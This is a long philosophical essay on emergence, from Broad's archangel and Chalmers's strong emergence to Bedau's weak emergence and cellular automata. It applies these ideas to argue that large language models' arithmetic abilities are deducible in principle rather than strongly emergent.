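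A mechanist accepts the first three claims and rejects the fourth. Let $P$ be one of the characteristic properties, and let $K$ be everything there is to know about the parts in isolation and in other wholes. The emergentist then holds that

$$R(A,B,C) \rightarrow P \;\text{ is a law of nature, but }\; K,\, R(A,B,C) \nvdash P$$

where $\nvdash$ means that the statement on the right can't be deduced from those on the left. Since $R(A,B,C)$ is among the premises, the person attempting the deduction knows exactly how the parts are arranged. Emergence in this sense is compatible with strict determination. Broad says that silver and chlorine completely determine the properties of silver chloride, because every whole with that composition has them and nothing else does. Philosophers now say that such properties supervene on the parts, meaning that two things can't differ in these properties without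 some difference in their parts or arrangement.

Whether a whole's behaviour can be deduced from its parts depends on what the deduction may use. Broad points out that even the simplest deduction needs a law of composition, a rule for how the parts' separate behaviour combines. Suppose two taps each fill a tank at a known rate when running alone. It doesn't follow logically that together they deliver the sum. If they share a pipe, each may slow the other, and if one is hot and the other cold, the water changes volume as it mixes. Velocities also need a rule. Three miles an hour in one direction and four at right angles to it combine to $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ miles an hour, and Broad insists that people learned this kind of rule from experience.

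Broad thought mechanics differs from chemistry because its law of composition carries over to new cases. Someone who has never seen a clock can predict what it will do from its plan, using what they have learned from other springs and wheels. Broad knew of no comparable law for silver chloride. Chemists could study silver, chlorine and all their other compounds and still have no idea what silver chloride would be like. The law connecting its properties with those of its elements would be "unique and ultimate". Chemists could discover it only by studying samples of silver chloride, and could apply it only to other samples of the same compound.

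In *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, Hilbert and Sartenaer recount an early objection to Broad, in which critics asked why the laws of motion should be knowable without experience when the laws of chemistry are not. Hilbert and Sartenaer think the critics were right, but the objection misses Broad's argument, since he says that both kinds of law come from experience. He doubts whether experience of other compounds would ever be enough for us to know the laws of a new one.

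Broad then applies the definition to the sciences. He imagines matter in a series of orders, where the things in each order consist of things from the order below, as living bodies consist of chemical compounds. An intra-ordinal law connects properties within one order. A trans-ordinal law connects neighbouring orders. Under such a law, lower-order things in a certain arrangement have a property that no one could have deduced from the laws of composition found in the lower orders. If life is emergent, the power to reproduce might be such a property. Much about the heartbeat might still follow from chemistry and mechanics, and mass is not specific to living things. Broad writes that the only peculiarity of a trans-ordinal law is that scientists must wait for an actual instance before they can discover it. Once they know the law, they can use it for predictions like any other.

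### The archangel and the smell of ammonia

The words "even in theory" matter most in this definition, because mechanists could always say that the deduction exists but is too hard, or that atoms are too small for anyone to observe their structure. Broad therefore replaces the atomic physicist Ernest Rutherford with a "mathematical archangel" who can carry out any calculation and sees atoms as easily as people see haystacks. If chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel can predict the behaviour of every compound in advance. If it is emergent, he has to look at a sample of silver chloride to find out its properties, just as a human chemist does.

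Broad's other archangel example is ammonia, the molecule that later puzzled Anderson as a student. Here Broad assumes, for the sake of argument, that chemistry is mechanistic. The archangel can then deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine, with three hydrogen atoms for every nitrogen atom, to form a gas that dissolves readily in water. He also knows ammonia's exact microscopic structure. But he can't deduce its smell. He can predict changes in the lining of the nose and in the nerves behind it, but he couldn't know that they come with a smell, or with that particular smell, unless he smelled ammonia himself or heard about it from someone who had.

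Broad is much more confident about the smell than about silver chloride. He leaves the status of chemistry and biology open, and concedes that a physical law may look emergent only because of ignorance about microscopic structure or "our mathematical incompetence". New physics could therefore prove him wrong about silver chloride. But he thinks no discovery in physics could change his conclusion about smells and colours, because the archangel already knows all the physics. David Chalmers's later definition of strong emergence, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* gives it, likewise says that the lower level determines the emergent phenomenon, but that the phenomenon cannot be deduced from it even in principle.

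### Quantum mechanics and the decline

McLaughlin works out what emergent laws would mean in terms of physics. If they affect how matter moves, there must be what he calls configurational forces, fundamental forces that only certain arrangements of particles exert and that no two particles exert by themselves. The equation of motion for particle $i$ would be

$$m_i\,\mathbf{a}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{F}_{ij} + \mathbf{F}_i^{R}$$

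where $m_i$ is its mass, $\mathbf{a}_i$ its acceleration, $\mathbf{F}_{ij}$ the force on it from particle $j$, and $\mathbf{F}_i^{R}$ an extra force that is zero unless the particles form the arrangement $R$. Newton's laws don't rule this out, since they relate acceleration to total force and leave open what forces there are. Alexander Bain, a follower of Mill, argued in 1870 that new forces of this sort needn't violate the conservation of energy. Quantum mechanics doesn't rule them out either, because an emergentist could add a term for the arrangement to the energy operator $H$. McLaughlin therefore finds no philosophical mistake in the view.

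Chemistry, however, seems to manage without the extra term. For the particles in a molecule, physicists ordinarily write

$$H = \sum_i \frac{p_i^2}{2m_i} + \sum_{i<j} \frac{q_i q_j}{4\pi\varepsilon_0 r_{ij}}$$

The first sum is the energy of motion, where $p_i$ is a particle's momentum. The second is the electrical energy of each pair of particles, where $q_i$ and $q_j$ are their charges, $r_{ij}$ is the distance between them and $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant. Nothing in the formula refers to molecules. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied quantum mechanics to two hydrogen atoms. They found that if the spins of the two electrons are opposite, the energy falls as the atoms approach and reaches a minimum at a certain distance, so the atoms bind. Electrical forces and the general rules of quantum mechanics were enough to produce a chemical bond.

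Broad couldn't have known this in 1925. McLaughlin quotes the eminent chemist Walther Nernst, who as late as 1909 thought that bonding probably involved a force other than electricity. McLaughlin considers emergentism a reasonable hypothesis until quantum mechanics, and later molecular biology, made it look hopeless. He finds "not a scintilla of evidence" today for configurational forces.

Hilbert and Sartenaer accept that the movement declined but dispute the cause. They found no sign in the literature of the period that anyone regarded quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism. Some saw it as support. William Morton Wheeler, an entomologist, listed quantum theory among the evidence for emergence at a philosophy congress in 1926, and the physicist Niels Bohr wrote in 1933 that biology must take the existence of life as an elementary fact that can't be explained.

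Hilbert and Sartenaer argue that philosophical criticism ended the movement. In 1926 Stephen Pepper presented emergentists with a dilemma: if emergent properties depend completely on the parts, they add nothing to materialism, and if they are independent of the parts, the result is close to a dualism of matter and something else. Logical empiricists, who wanted to unify the sciences and rid philosophy of untestable claims, rejected natural piety. Hilbert and Sartenaer add that emergence became respectable again in the 1960s and 1970s, as logical empiricism was losing its influence, although quantum mechanics was still accepted.

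This is a good case against McLaughlin's history, but it gives little support to emergentism itself. Hilbert and Sartenaer expressly leave aside whether emergentism is false. Bohr's remark is about life, so it doesn't support emergentism about the chemical bond, Mill's and Broad's main example. Even if people abandoned emergentism for poor reasons or for none, Heitler and London's calculation would still count against it.

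The derivation of chemistry from physics does have a gap, though. Scerri (2024), in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry’s Views on Molecular Structure*, describes the long-standing problem that physicists can't strictly derive molecular structure from quantum mechanics. Two compounds with the same atoms in different arrangements have the same $H$, so the formula above doesn't distinguish them. Broad happens to mention such a pair, acetone and propionaldehyde, which both have three carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen.

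This makes Broad's ammonia story less secure, because there the archangel works out the structure himself, and that step may be harder to justify than Broad supposed. Anderson's challenge to predict ammonia's inversion without first thinking of a pyramid is about much the same step. It doesn't restore silver chloride as an example of emergence, because Broad's definition gives the archangel the arrangement $R$ from the start.

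### Three-digit addition by Broad's definition

GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition passes Mill's test for novelty, but so does nearly everything else about a neural network. In a simple version, an artificial neuron multiplies each input by a parameter, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero:

$$y = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$$

Suppose the first input contributes $2$ and the second $-3$. Alone, the first gives an output of $2$ and the second gives $0$, so their separate effects sum to $2$. Together they give $\max(0, -1) = 0$. The Composition of Causes therefore fails in a single neuron, even though the neuron's output is easy to calculate. It also fails in the small networks that can't add, so Mill's test doesn't pick out the ability that the large network has and they lack.

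Broad's definition is more discriminating. Let the parts be the network's artificial neurons and other simple operations, and let $R$ be their arrangement in the 175-billion-parameter model, including the value of every parameter. The property $P$ is getting most three-digit sums right. Broad's fourth claim mentions knowledge of the parts "in other wholes", and smaller language models are other wholes with the same kinds of parts. Broad's definition therefore sounds much like that of Wei and colleagues, which refers to extrapolation from smaller models.

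But the archangel could predict GPT-3's answers. The rules for combining the operations are the same in large and small networks, so he could learn them from a small one. Given the large network's parameters, he could then calculate the model's answer to a sum such as 347 + 231, one multiplication at a time. By repeating this for every sum in the test, he could work out the score without anyone running the model. The calculation is enormous, but Broad calls mathematical difficulty a "trivial qualification" for his purpose. By his definition, GPT-3's addition is no more emergent than the behaviour of a clock. His argument about smells doesn't show that it is emergent either, because whether a model can add depends only on which digits it produces.

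Wei and colleagues use a much weaker criterion, requiring only that extrapolation fail in practice. The person extrapolating knows much less than the archangel, because they start from the scores of a few smaller models, not from the large model's parameters. Even an archangel would fail with only the scores, since any number of curves pass through the same few points. An ability can therefore be unpredictable from one body of information and deducible from another, which is why Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that emergence is always relative to a theory.

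Broad wrote that, whatever the ultimate truth, chemists and physiologists have to behave "as if the complexes with which they deal had emergent properties", because they can't deduce those properties from the components. OpenAI's researchers were in the same position in 2020. To find out whether a network of 175 billion parameters could add three-digit numbers, they had to train one and test it, much as Broad's chemist had to examine a sample of silver chloride.

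## Strong emergence and why a trained network does not show it

Later philosophers took up Broad's idea under the name "strong emergence" and explained more exactly how a property can depend on a system's parts without being deducible from them. With their accounts, we can check a trained language model against the definition step by step.

### Determined but not deducible

The usual definition comes from Chalmers, who gives it in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), an early version of his essay *Strong and weak emergence* (2006). He calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent with respect to a low-level domain if nobody could deduce truths about it, even in principle, from truths in that domain. He calls it weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected, given the principles that govern that domain.

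A strongly emergent phenomenon can still supervene on the lower level, which means that two things can't differ in the phenomenon without also differing at the lower level. This may be true in every possible world, or only given the laws of nature. For example, the colours of all the pixels on a screen determine whether it shows a triangle, and they do so in every possible world, whatever its laws. The masses of two planets and the distance between them also determine the gravitational force, but only because of the law of gravity. If gravity were twice as strong, the same planets at the same distance would attract each other with twice the force.

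In Chalmers's terms, the triangle supervenes logically on the pixels, while the force supervenes only naturally on the masses and the distance. A strongly emergent property supervenes naturally but not logically on the lower level. Let $L$ be all the low-level truths, $H$ a truth about the high-level phenomenon, and $B$ a further basic law that connects the two levels. Then

$$L \nvdash H \quad\text{but}\quad L,\, B \vdash H$$

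where $B$ has the role of Broad's trans-ordinal laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a difficulty with relying on supervenience alone. G. E. Moore and like-minded moral philosophers held that moral features follow from natural ones with full necessity and are nevertheless fundamental. A test based on supervenience would wrongly class such features as weakly emergent, so deducibility seems the safer criterion.

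Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still couldn't deduce what it is like to see red. He expects nothing comparable in chemistry, biology or economics.

### Downward causation and causal closure

This definition leaves open whether a strongly emergent property has any effects. If it changes how the parts of the system behave, this is the downward causation that Lloyd Morgan defended. Basic laws would then specify how certain high-level configurations affect the parts, and the ordinary low-level laws would be incomplete. Chalmers finds the idea coherent but knows of no definite example. His best candidate comes from interpretations of quantum mechanics on which a system evolves smoothly until a measurement makes it jump to a definite state. If only a special kind of high-level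 event counts as a measurement, the rule for the jump is a basic law about how high-level events affect the parts.

Downward causation conflicts with the causal closure of physics, the principle that every fundamental physical effect has a purely physical cause at the fundamental level. Suppose that thirst is strongly emergent and makes someone reach for a glass. For the arm to move, particles in the person's nerves and muscles have to move. If physics doesn't fully account for their movement, causal closure is false. If it does, the thirst seems to play no part in causing it, a problem that Jaegwon Kim developed into his exclusion argument.

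Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, describe the same choice in terms of prediction. A theory of the parts predicts how those parts will behave together. If the prediction fails, the theory was wrong or incomplete. If it succeeds, the behaviour of the whole follows from the theory and isn't strongly emergent. They infer that if consciousness were strongly emergent, quantum field theory, the current physics of particles, would make false predictions about electrons in the brain.

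On some versions of strong emergence, a phenomenon can resist deduction without breaking causal closure. Epiphenomenalists, for example, hold that conscious experience depends on the brain but has no effects. In that case the electrons move exactly as physicists predict, and still nobody can deduce the experience. A serious difficulty with this position is that a person's pain would play no part in causing their belief that they are in pain. *Lonergan's Oddly Strong Theory of Emergence* discusses a different combination, in which higher-level features are deducible and closure holds, but wholes have new causal powers.

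### Which kinds of emergence change the laws for the parts

Carroll and Parola classify emergence by how a detailed theory relates to a less detailed one. In the detailed theory, a system has a state $a$, and a rule $E_\alpha$ gives its state a moment later. A map $\Phi$ turns each detailed state into a summary, and a second rule, $E_\beta$, predicts how the summary changes. The less detailed theory emerges from the detailed one if, at least approximately,

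$$\Phi(E_\alpha[a]) = E_\beta[\Phi(a)]$$

For example, an astronomer could predict the Earth's path around the Sun by tracking every particle in the Earth and then working out their centre of mass. Working out the centre of mass first and predicting the path of that single point is far easier and gives the same answer.

| Type of emergence | Relation between the levels | Example | Does the law for the parts change? |
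|---|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | The detailed theory has no separate parts | Classical mechanics from quantum mechanics | No |
| 1, local | Each large thing consists of its own group of small things | A fluid and its molecules | No |
| 2, nonlocal | Large-scale quantities depend on many scattered parts | A treaty between countries | It can, but need not |
| 3, augmented | The large scale has extra variables that the parts don't fix | Consciousness, on some theories | Yes |

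A change would appear in the rule for a single part, such as one electron. In simplified notation, the rule is

$$a_i(t+\Delta t) = S_i + I_i + \sigma_i(a)\,X_i$$

where $S_i$ is what part $i$ would do alone, $I_i$ is the ordinary influence of other parts, and $X_i$ is a new influence. The factor $\sigma_i$ depends on the state of the whole system. It is zero when a few particles collide in an accelerator, but it might not be zero when atoms form a brain. In Type 2, $X_i$ depends only on the states of the parts. In Type 3, it also depends on the extra large-scale variables.

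Physicists could therefore have tested the known laws very precisely on small systems without noticing the extra term. But Carroll and Parola see no reason in current physics to believe that such a term exists. Anyone who proposed one would have to show that the resulting equations make sense, have no runaway solutions, and satisfy conservation laws at least as closely as experiments require.

Carroll and Parola's categories don't quite match the older ones. McLaughlin's configurational forces depend only on the arrangement of the particles, so they belong to Type 2, which Carroll and Parola count as weak emergence. Type 3 is more radical than Chalmers's view. It allows the same state of the parts to occur with different states of the whole, whereas Chalmers thinks a duplicate of someone's brain would have the same experiences.

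### Missing evidence and the collapse objection

No experiment has yet revealed such a term. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this lack of evidence, which McLaughlin also stressed, as a more serious problem than any inconsistency with physics. Defenders of strong emergence reply that physicists have added basic laws before, for electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force, when the known laws couldn't explain what they observed. This is a good answer to the objection that new basic laws are unscientific. But physicists accepted the weak force because they had measurements of radioactive decay to explain, and emergentists have no comparable measurements from brains or cells.

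Even a successful experiment wouldn't satisfy critics who raise the collapse objection. Two-part glue illustrates their point. The resin and the hardener are both runny, but the mixture sets hard. A full description of the resin would include the fact that it sets hard when mixed with the hardener, so the hardness isn't new relative to the ingredients. Similarly, if electrons behave unusually in brains, every electron has always had a disposition to do so. Complete knowledge of electrons would include this disposition, so the unusual behaviour would be deducible. According to *Emergent Causal Laws and Physical Laws* (Dosanjh, 2020), the problem is that a sufficiently generous inventory of the physical world can account for the emergent properties.

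Some emergentists reply that having a power differs from having a disposition to produce it. Resin, for example, can help make something hard without being hard itself. Others define emergence relative to a list of basic interactions, so that a power counts as new if the interactions on the list don't produce it. Sydney Shoemaker accepts that the parts have the relevant powers all along, but calls them latent because they take effect only in certain wholes. Umut Baysan and Jessica Wilson argue that strong emergence escapes collapse if it is defined by new powers. *Power emergentism and the collapse problem* rejects that defence and proposes an account based on explanation instead.

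Much of this dispute seems to be about how to classify the laws. Chalmers notes that adding complicated clauses for special configurations could always make the low-level laws complete again. But nobody could have learned those clauses from simpler systems, which is why Broad limited the archangel to knowledge of the parts in isolation and in other wholes. If physicists did find that electrons behave differently in brains, it would be a remarkable discovery whether or not they called the behaviour emergent. Nobody could make a discovery like that about a trained network, because people wrote the rules for its parts.

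### The argument from deducibility

Broad's archangel could calculate GPT-3's score from its parameters. Spelled out for Chalmers's definition, the argument that a language model's ability to add isn't strongly emergent has six steps:

1. The network's parameters (also called weights), the prompt and the random seed fix every piece of text that the network produces, through arithmetic that a program specifies.
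2. Anyone who knew all of these could, with enough time, calculate the text.
3. The text, together with the rules of arithmetic and decimal notation, settles whether the answer to a sum is correct.
4. Therefore, someone with this knowledge could deduce which sums the network gets right.
5. An ability is strongly emergent only if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from truths at the lower level.
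6. Therefore, the network's ability to add is not strongly emergent with respect to its parameters and arithmetic.

For GPT-3's 2,000 sums $a_k + b_k$, the deduction amounts to calculating

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2000}\sum_{k=1}^{2000}\mathbf{1}\big[F(\theta, x_k, s) = a_k + b_k\big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_k$ for the prompt containing the $k$-th sum, $s$ for the seed and $F$ for the program's whole calculation. The bracket equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A network of GPT-3's size needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token it processes, or about 350 billion operations. At one operation a second, a person would need about 11,000 years per token. A person could therefore do the calculation only in principle, but every step is ordinary arithmetic.

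The first premise includes a seed because language models often choose their words at random. Suppose a model gives "578" a probability of 70 percent and "588" a probability of 30 percent. The program takes a number between 0 and 1 from a random number generator and writes "578" if the number is below 0.7. Most random number generators are formulas that start from a seed, so the same seed always leads to the same choice. If the program used radioactive decay instead, one could deduce the probability of each answer but not which answer the program would write. That unpredictability would come from the lower level, where the random number enters, so it wouldn't be a new feature of the whole.

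Rounding is another source of variation, as Vladimír Havlík notes in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds down to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Chips that do many additions at once may not always do them in the same order, so the "specified arithmetic" in the first premise has to include the order of operations and the rounding.

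Havlík accepts that a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic, but maintains that there is no analytical way to infer what the whole network can do from the behaviour of its neurons. If "analytical" means a short cut around the arithmetic, he may well be right, and Mark Bedau's definition of weak emergence covers such cases. But Chalmers's definition of strong emergence requires that no deduction be possible, however long. In a 1990 note, Chalmers listed neural networks among systems whose high-level properties are deducible, though perhaps with great difficulty. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, compares multi-digit arithmetic in language models to temperature, a property that no single particle has but that physicists can calculate from the motion of many.

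The argument also excludes downward causation within the network. The extra term $\sigma_i X_i$ in Carroll and Parola's rule is zero because the program contains no such term. If an artificial neuron in a large network gave a different number from the one determined by its inputs and parameters, engineers would look for a bug or a hardware fault, because they use the rule to judge whether the machine is working. Physicists, by contrast, might revise their laws if an electron behaved unexpectedly.

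### Concepts missing from the lower level

A description of a network's calculations includes billions of additions, but none of them is 347 + 231, so the concept of a three-digit sum has to come from somewhere else. In *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology*, Ellis (2020) counts emergence as strong when deducing the higher level requires concepts borrowed from it. He accepts Chalmers's definitions but holds that a deduction must take its concepts as well as its facts from the lower level, with only general procedures such as averaging to help.

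His main example is the crystal. The basic laws treat every place in space alike, whereas a crystal has atoms in some places and gaps in others. Let $m$ be the theory of the particles, $S$ a shift in space that leaves $m$ unchanged, and $C$ any averaging procedure that treats all places alike. Then

$$S(C(m)) = C(S(m)) = C(m)$$

so the averaged theory treats all places alike too, and can't describe a crystal. Physicists get the right results by putting the lattice into the theory themselves. They also add phonons, vibrations of the whole lattice that behave like particles. Ellis concludes that the theory of the particles is causally incomplete and that the lattice acts downwards on the electrons.

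Ellis extends this argument to digital computers. The equations for electrons and ions contain nothing like the "if this, then that" of a program, yet changing the program changes how electrons flow through the chip. On this view, a language model's ability to add is strongly emergent, and so is a pocket calculator's. Small networks that fail at three-digit sums also run on chips, so his criterion doesn't identify anything that appears only in large networks.

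The crystal argument shows that the laws alone aren't enough. But Chalmers's definition allows every low-level truth, including where each atom is, and the positions of the atoms in a crystal already lack the symmetry of the laws. Chalmers makes a similar point about chemistry. Even if nobody could derive its laws from those of physics, someone who knew where every atom was at every moment could plausibly work out where the molecules were. A complete physical description would also include the voltages that steer the chip's electrons, because those voltages come from other electric charges in the machine. Carroll and Parola use the phrase "counterfeit downward causation" for cases that only look like control from a higher level.

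Ellis answers such appeals to complete data by arguing that quantum events are partly random and chaotic systems magnify tiny differences, so complete knowledge of the particles at one time isn't enough to determine what happens later. That is a reason to doubt that anyone could deduce a system's future from its past, but not that the current positions of the atoms fix the crystal's current shape. Ellis also concedes that one could trace a process atom by atom, but objects that this wouldn't reveal what was driving it. That may be true, but a deduction can be complete without being a good explanation.

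For three-digit addition, the missing concept only needs a definition. A network answers a sum correctly if it produces the digits that stand for the total in decimal notation. Nobody would find this definition by inspecting the parameters, but learning it does not require observing the network either. OpenAI's researchers could have written down their scoring rule before they trained any model. By contrast, Broad's archangel could define the smell of ammonia as whatever people smell when ammonia reaches their noses and still have no idea what it is like.

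### Training data, users and consciousness

Whether an answer is correct also depends on people's conventions. Imagine a community that writes numbers with the units first, so that "347" means seven hundred and forty-three. A network that answers 347 + 285 with 632 would be right for us and wrong for them, even though the network is the same. *Types and Forms of Emergence* includes a classification by Yaneer Bar-Yam that counts properties relating a system to its environment as strongly emergent. These properties need not be strongly emergent by Chalmers's definition if the lower level includes the environment. For example, we can't deduce which doors a key opens from the key alone, but we can if we also measure the locks. The third premise allows for this by including the rules of decimal notation.

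The training data also lie outside the finished network, but they affect its answers only through the parameters. A network with the same parameters would give the same answers even if someone had typed them in by chance. Training is also specified arithmetic, so a perfect calculator who knew the starting parameters, the texts and their order, and any random choices made during training could deduce the final parameters. Havlík cites a finding that changing a single starting weight by about $10^{-10}$ can alter the outcome as much as choosing new values for all the weights. Chaotic systems such as the weather have this kind of sensitivity. But a computer stores each weight with a limited number of digits, so the calculator can know the starting weights exactly, while the starting state of the weather can't be known exactly.

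*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) argues that the more information about the world language already contains, the weaker the claims that language models show emergence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also holds that claims of emergence need more evidence for systems that adapt to complex inputs, such as language models, than for collections of simple, similar parts that follow local rules.

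Consciousness might be a separate case. If a language model were conscious and Chalmers is right that nobody can deduce consciousness from physical facts, someone could calculate everything the model would ever write and still not know what it is like to be that model, or whether it is like anything. No definition would close this gap the way the rules of decimal notation do for sums. But the experience couldn't change the model's answers, because the arithmetic determines them.

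## Weak emergence as what only simulation can reveal

The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a system's behaviour weakly emergent if the only way to find out what the system will do is to work through every step. Some predictions have a short cut. An astronomer, for example, can work out where the Moon will be on a date far in the future without first working out where it will be every night until then. Someone with unlimited patience could calculate every answer a trained network gives, but they might have to work through every step.

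### Three meanings of weak emergence

Other philosophers use the term differently. Chalmers applies it to phenomena that are unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level, so whether a phenomenon qualifies depends partly on the observer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the version metaphysicians usually have in mind as the view that things such as cells and organisms are real and aren't identical to combinations of basic physical things, even though basic physical things completely determine them. A tornado, for example, consists of air and dust at every moment but doesn't need any particular molecule. *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence* (Wilson, 2024) describes metaphysical emergence in general as material dependence combined with distinct existence and distinct causal influence. Philosophers disagree about how a physically realised property could have an influence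 of its own.

Each meaning covers cases that the others leave out. In a room of 23 people, it is more likely than not that two share a birthday. Most people find this surprising, but a short calculation proves it, so it fits Chalmers's meaning and not Bedau's. The temperature of a gas follows from the average energy of its molecules by a simple formula, yet a metaphysician may hold that temperature is something distinct. If a machine shuffles a pack of cards a thousand times by some complicated rule, we might be able to work out the final order only by going through every shuffle, although that order surprises nobody and isn't a new kind of thing.

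### Bedau's definition

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) defines weak emergence for a system $S$ made of small parts. Each part has a state at each moment, called a microstate. A macrostate is a property of the whole system that consists entirely of these microstates and usually leaves out most of their detail, as an average does. A rule $D$, the microdynamic, determines how the microstates change. The external conditions are the system's starting state, anything that later enters or leaves it, and the results of any chance events. A macrostate $P$ is weakly emergent if and only if it "can be derived from $D$ and $S$'s external conditions but only by simulation".

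To simulate a system is to apply its rule over and over:

$$s_1 = D(s_0, e_0), \quad s_2 = D(s_1, e_1), \quad \ldots, \quad s_t = D(s_{t-1}, e_{t-1})$$

where $s_t$ stands for all the microstates at time $t$ and $e_t$ for the outside influences at that time. At the end, one checks whether $s_t$ has the property $P$. The work grows in proportion to how far ahead one wants to look. A short-cut derivation avoids this. If a savings account pays 3 percent a year, the balance after 40 years is the deposit times $1.03^{40}$, and nobody has to write down the 39 balances in between.

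A weakly emergent macrostate can be derived, so it fails Broad's test for emergence, which required that no deduction exist even in theory. Bedau accepts this, and he also insists that his definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, he imagines a genius like Newton who discovers a new short cut for deriving a macrostate that people had believed to be weakly emergent. The discovery would show that the macrostate had never been weakly emergent. The speed of calculation doesn't matter either, because a supercalculator of the kind Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined might finish in an instant but would still go through every step.

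### Gliders and the R-pentomino

Bedau's main examples come from the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It consists of an endless grid of square cells, each either alive or dead, and every cell has eight neighbours. At each step, a living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Three living cells in a vertical line turn into a horizontal line, because the two end cells die and the cells on either side of the middle one come alive. At the next step the line becomes vertical again.

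A glider is a pattern of five living cells that regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. If it starts at position $(x_0, y_0)$ and meets nothing on its way, its position after $4k$ steps is

$$(x_{4k},\, y_{4k}) = (x_0 + k,\; y_0 + k)$$

After a million steps, a glider in the Game of Life will have moved 250,000 cells both horizontally and vertically. Someone has to run the first four steps to establish the formula for its position, but can skip all the others. The glider's position is therefore not weakly emergent.

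The R-pentomino also has five living cells, in a shape roughly like the letter R. It grows irregularly, scattering debris and gliders. Bedau asks whether the number of living cells will keep increasing forever, as it does for some patterns. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to run the game. After 1,103 steps the R-pentomino settles down, leaving debris that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells, while the gliders keep travelling. After that, simulation is unnecessary, because anyone can see from the rule that each small pattern in the debris will either stay the same or repeat.

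Bedau admits that he has no proof that a short cut is impossible. Patterns in the Game of Life can work as a general-purpose computer, so no single procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. This doesn't rule out short cuts for particular patterns, and the glider has one. Bedau relies on experience instead of proof, which is reasonable, though a short cut could exist even if people have long failed to find one.

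Small changes to the rule can make simulation unnecessary. In a variant that Bedau calls Spreading Life, a dead cell comes alive if at least one neighbour is alive, and living cells never die. A single living cell then grows into a square of $(2t+1)^2$ cells after $t$ steps, so one can calculate on paper that there will be 4,870,849 cells after 1,103 steps. Bedau points out that both games consist only of cells that affect their neighbours. Weak emergence therefore doesn't mark a difference in what a system is made of or how causes operate in it.

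### A fact about the system or about us

Critics object that a definition in terms of derivations can only be about what reasoners can do. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Wilson argued in 2013 that this makes Bedau's notion epistemic. In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau (2008) considers three grounds for this view: genuine emergence might require irreducible downward causation, people might call things emergent only because they don't know a simpler explanation, or "complicated" might just mean complicated for humans. He replies that weak emergence is a complex pattern in the network of small-scale causes, and that this network exists whether or not anyone thinks about it.

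The objections about ignorance and human limits fail, given the undiscovered short cut and the supercalculator. Whether a short cut to a macrostate exists is an objective matter, just as the shortest road between two towns is the same length for every traveller, with or without a map. But the lack of a short cut doesn't add anything new to the world, so a critic who says that genuine emergence requires something new, such as a causal power, can accept that weak emergence is objective and still find it too little.

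Bedau claims more than objectivity for some cases of weak emergence, such as the glider gun, a pattern that emits gliders at regular intervals (every 46 steps in his example). He compares it with an irregular heap of cells that happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders. Following the individual cells is enough to derive the six gliders in both cases, but the gun's gliders also have a general explanation, which is that glider guns always emit gliders. The gun would have produced the same stream if something had destroyed the first six, and so would many guns with a different arrangement of cells. Bedau calls the gun's weak emergence robust and considers it ontological, whereas he considers the heap's merely epistemological.

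Robust weak emergence includes a harmless form of downward causation. A cell in the glider gun's line of fire is repeatedly alive for four steps and then dead for 42. We can explain this by the gun or by the cells that make it up. These explanations don't compete, because the gun is nothing more than those cells.

The distinction between the gun and the heap seems a good one, but it has little to do with simulation. The gun is more than an accident because of a stable regularity that holds for many arrangements of cells. Gliders are just as regular, even though their position isn't weakly emergent. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* proposes that a system's macrostates must also be algorithmically compressible, which means roughly that a description much shorter than a full list can capture them, such as "a glider every 46 steps". Compressibility is better evidence of a pattern in the world than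 the lack of a short cut.

### Prediction with less detail

Whether simulation is necessary can also depend on how much one wants to know. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, studied automata simpler than the Game of Life. The cells form a single row, and each is black or white. A cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns a next colour to each combination, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. Stephen Wolfram had proposed that most automata with complicated behaviour are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method of predicting them is much faster than running them.

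Israeli and Goldenfeld tried coarse-graining, which replaces many detailed variables with a few summary ones. They divided the row into blocks of $N$ cells and turned each block into one large cell by some map $P$. This works if the large cells follow a rule $g$ of their own, so that

$$P\big(f^{N}(a)\big) = g\big(P(a)\big)$$

for every starting row $a$, where $f^N$ stands for $N$ steps of the original rule. Carroll and Parola use nearly the same condition for emergence, but they allow it to hold approximately, whereas here it had to hold exactly. The search succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they failed with the other 16 only for lack of computing power.

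Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow a much simpler rule: a block is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. A stretch of 100 black blocks with white blocks at both ends therefore loses one block from each end per step and disappears after 50 steps, or 150 steps of the original automaton, however irregularly the individual cells around it behave.

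This counts as a short cut even by Bedau's standard. The proof requires checking only the 512 possible colourings of nine neighbouring cells, and the result holds for every starting row at all times. The same automaton can therefore have some macrostates that require simulation and others that don't.

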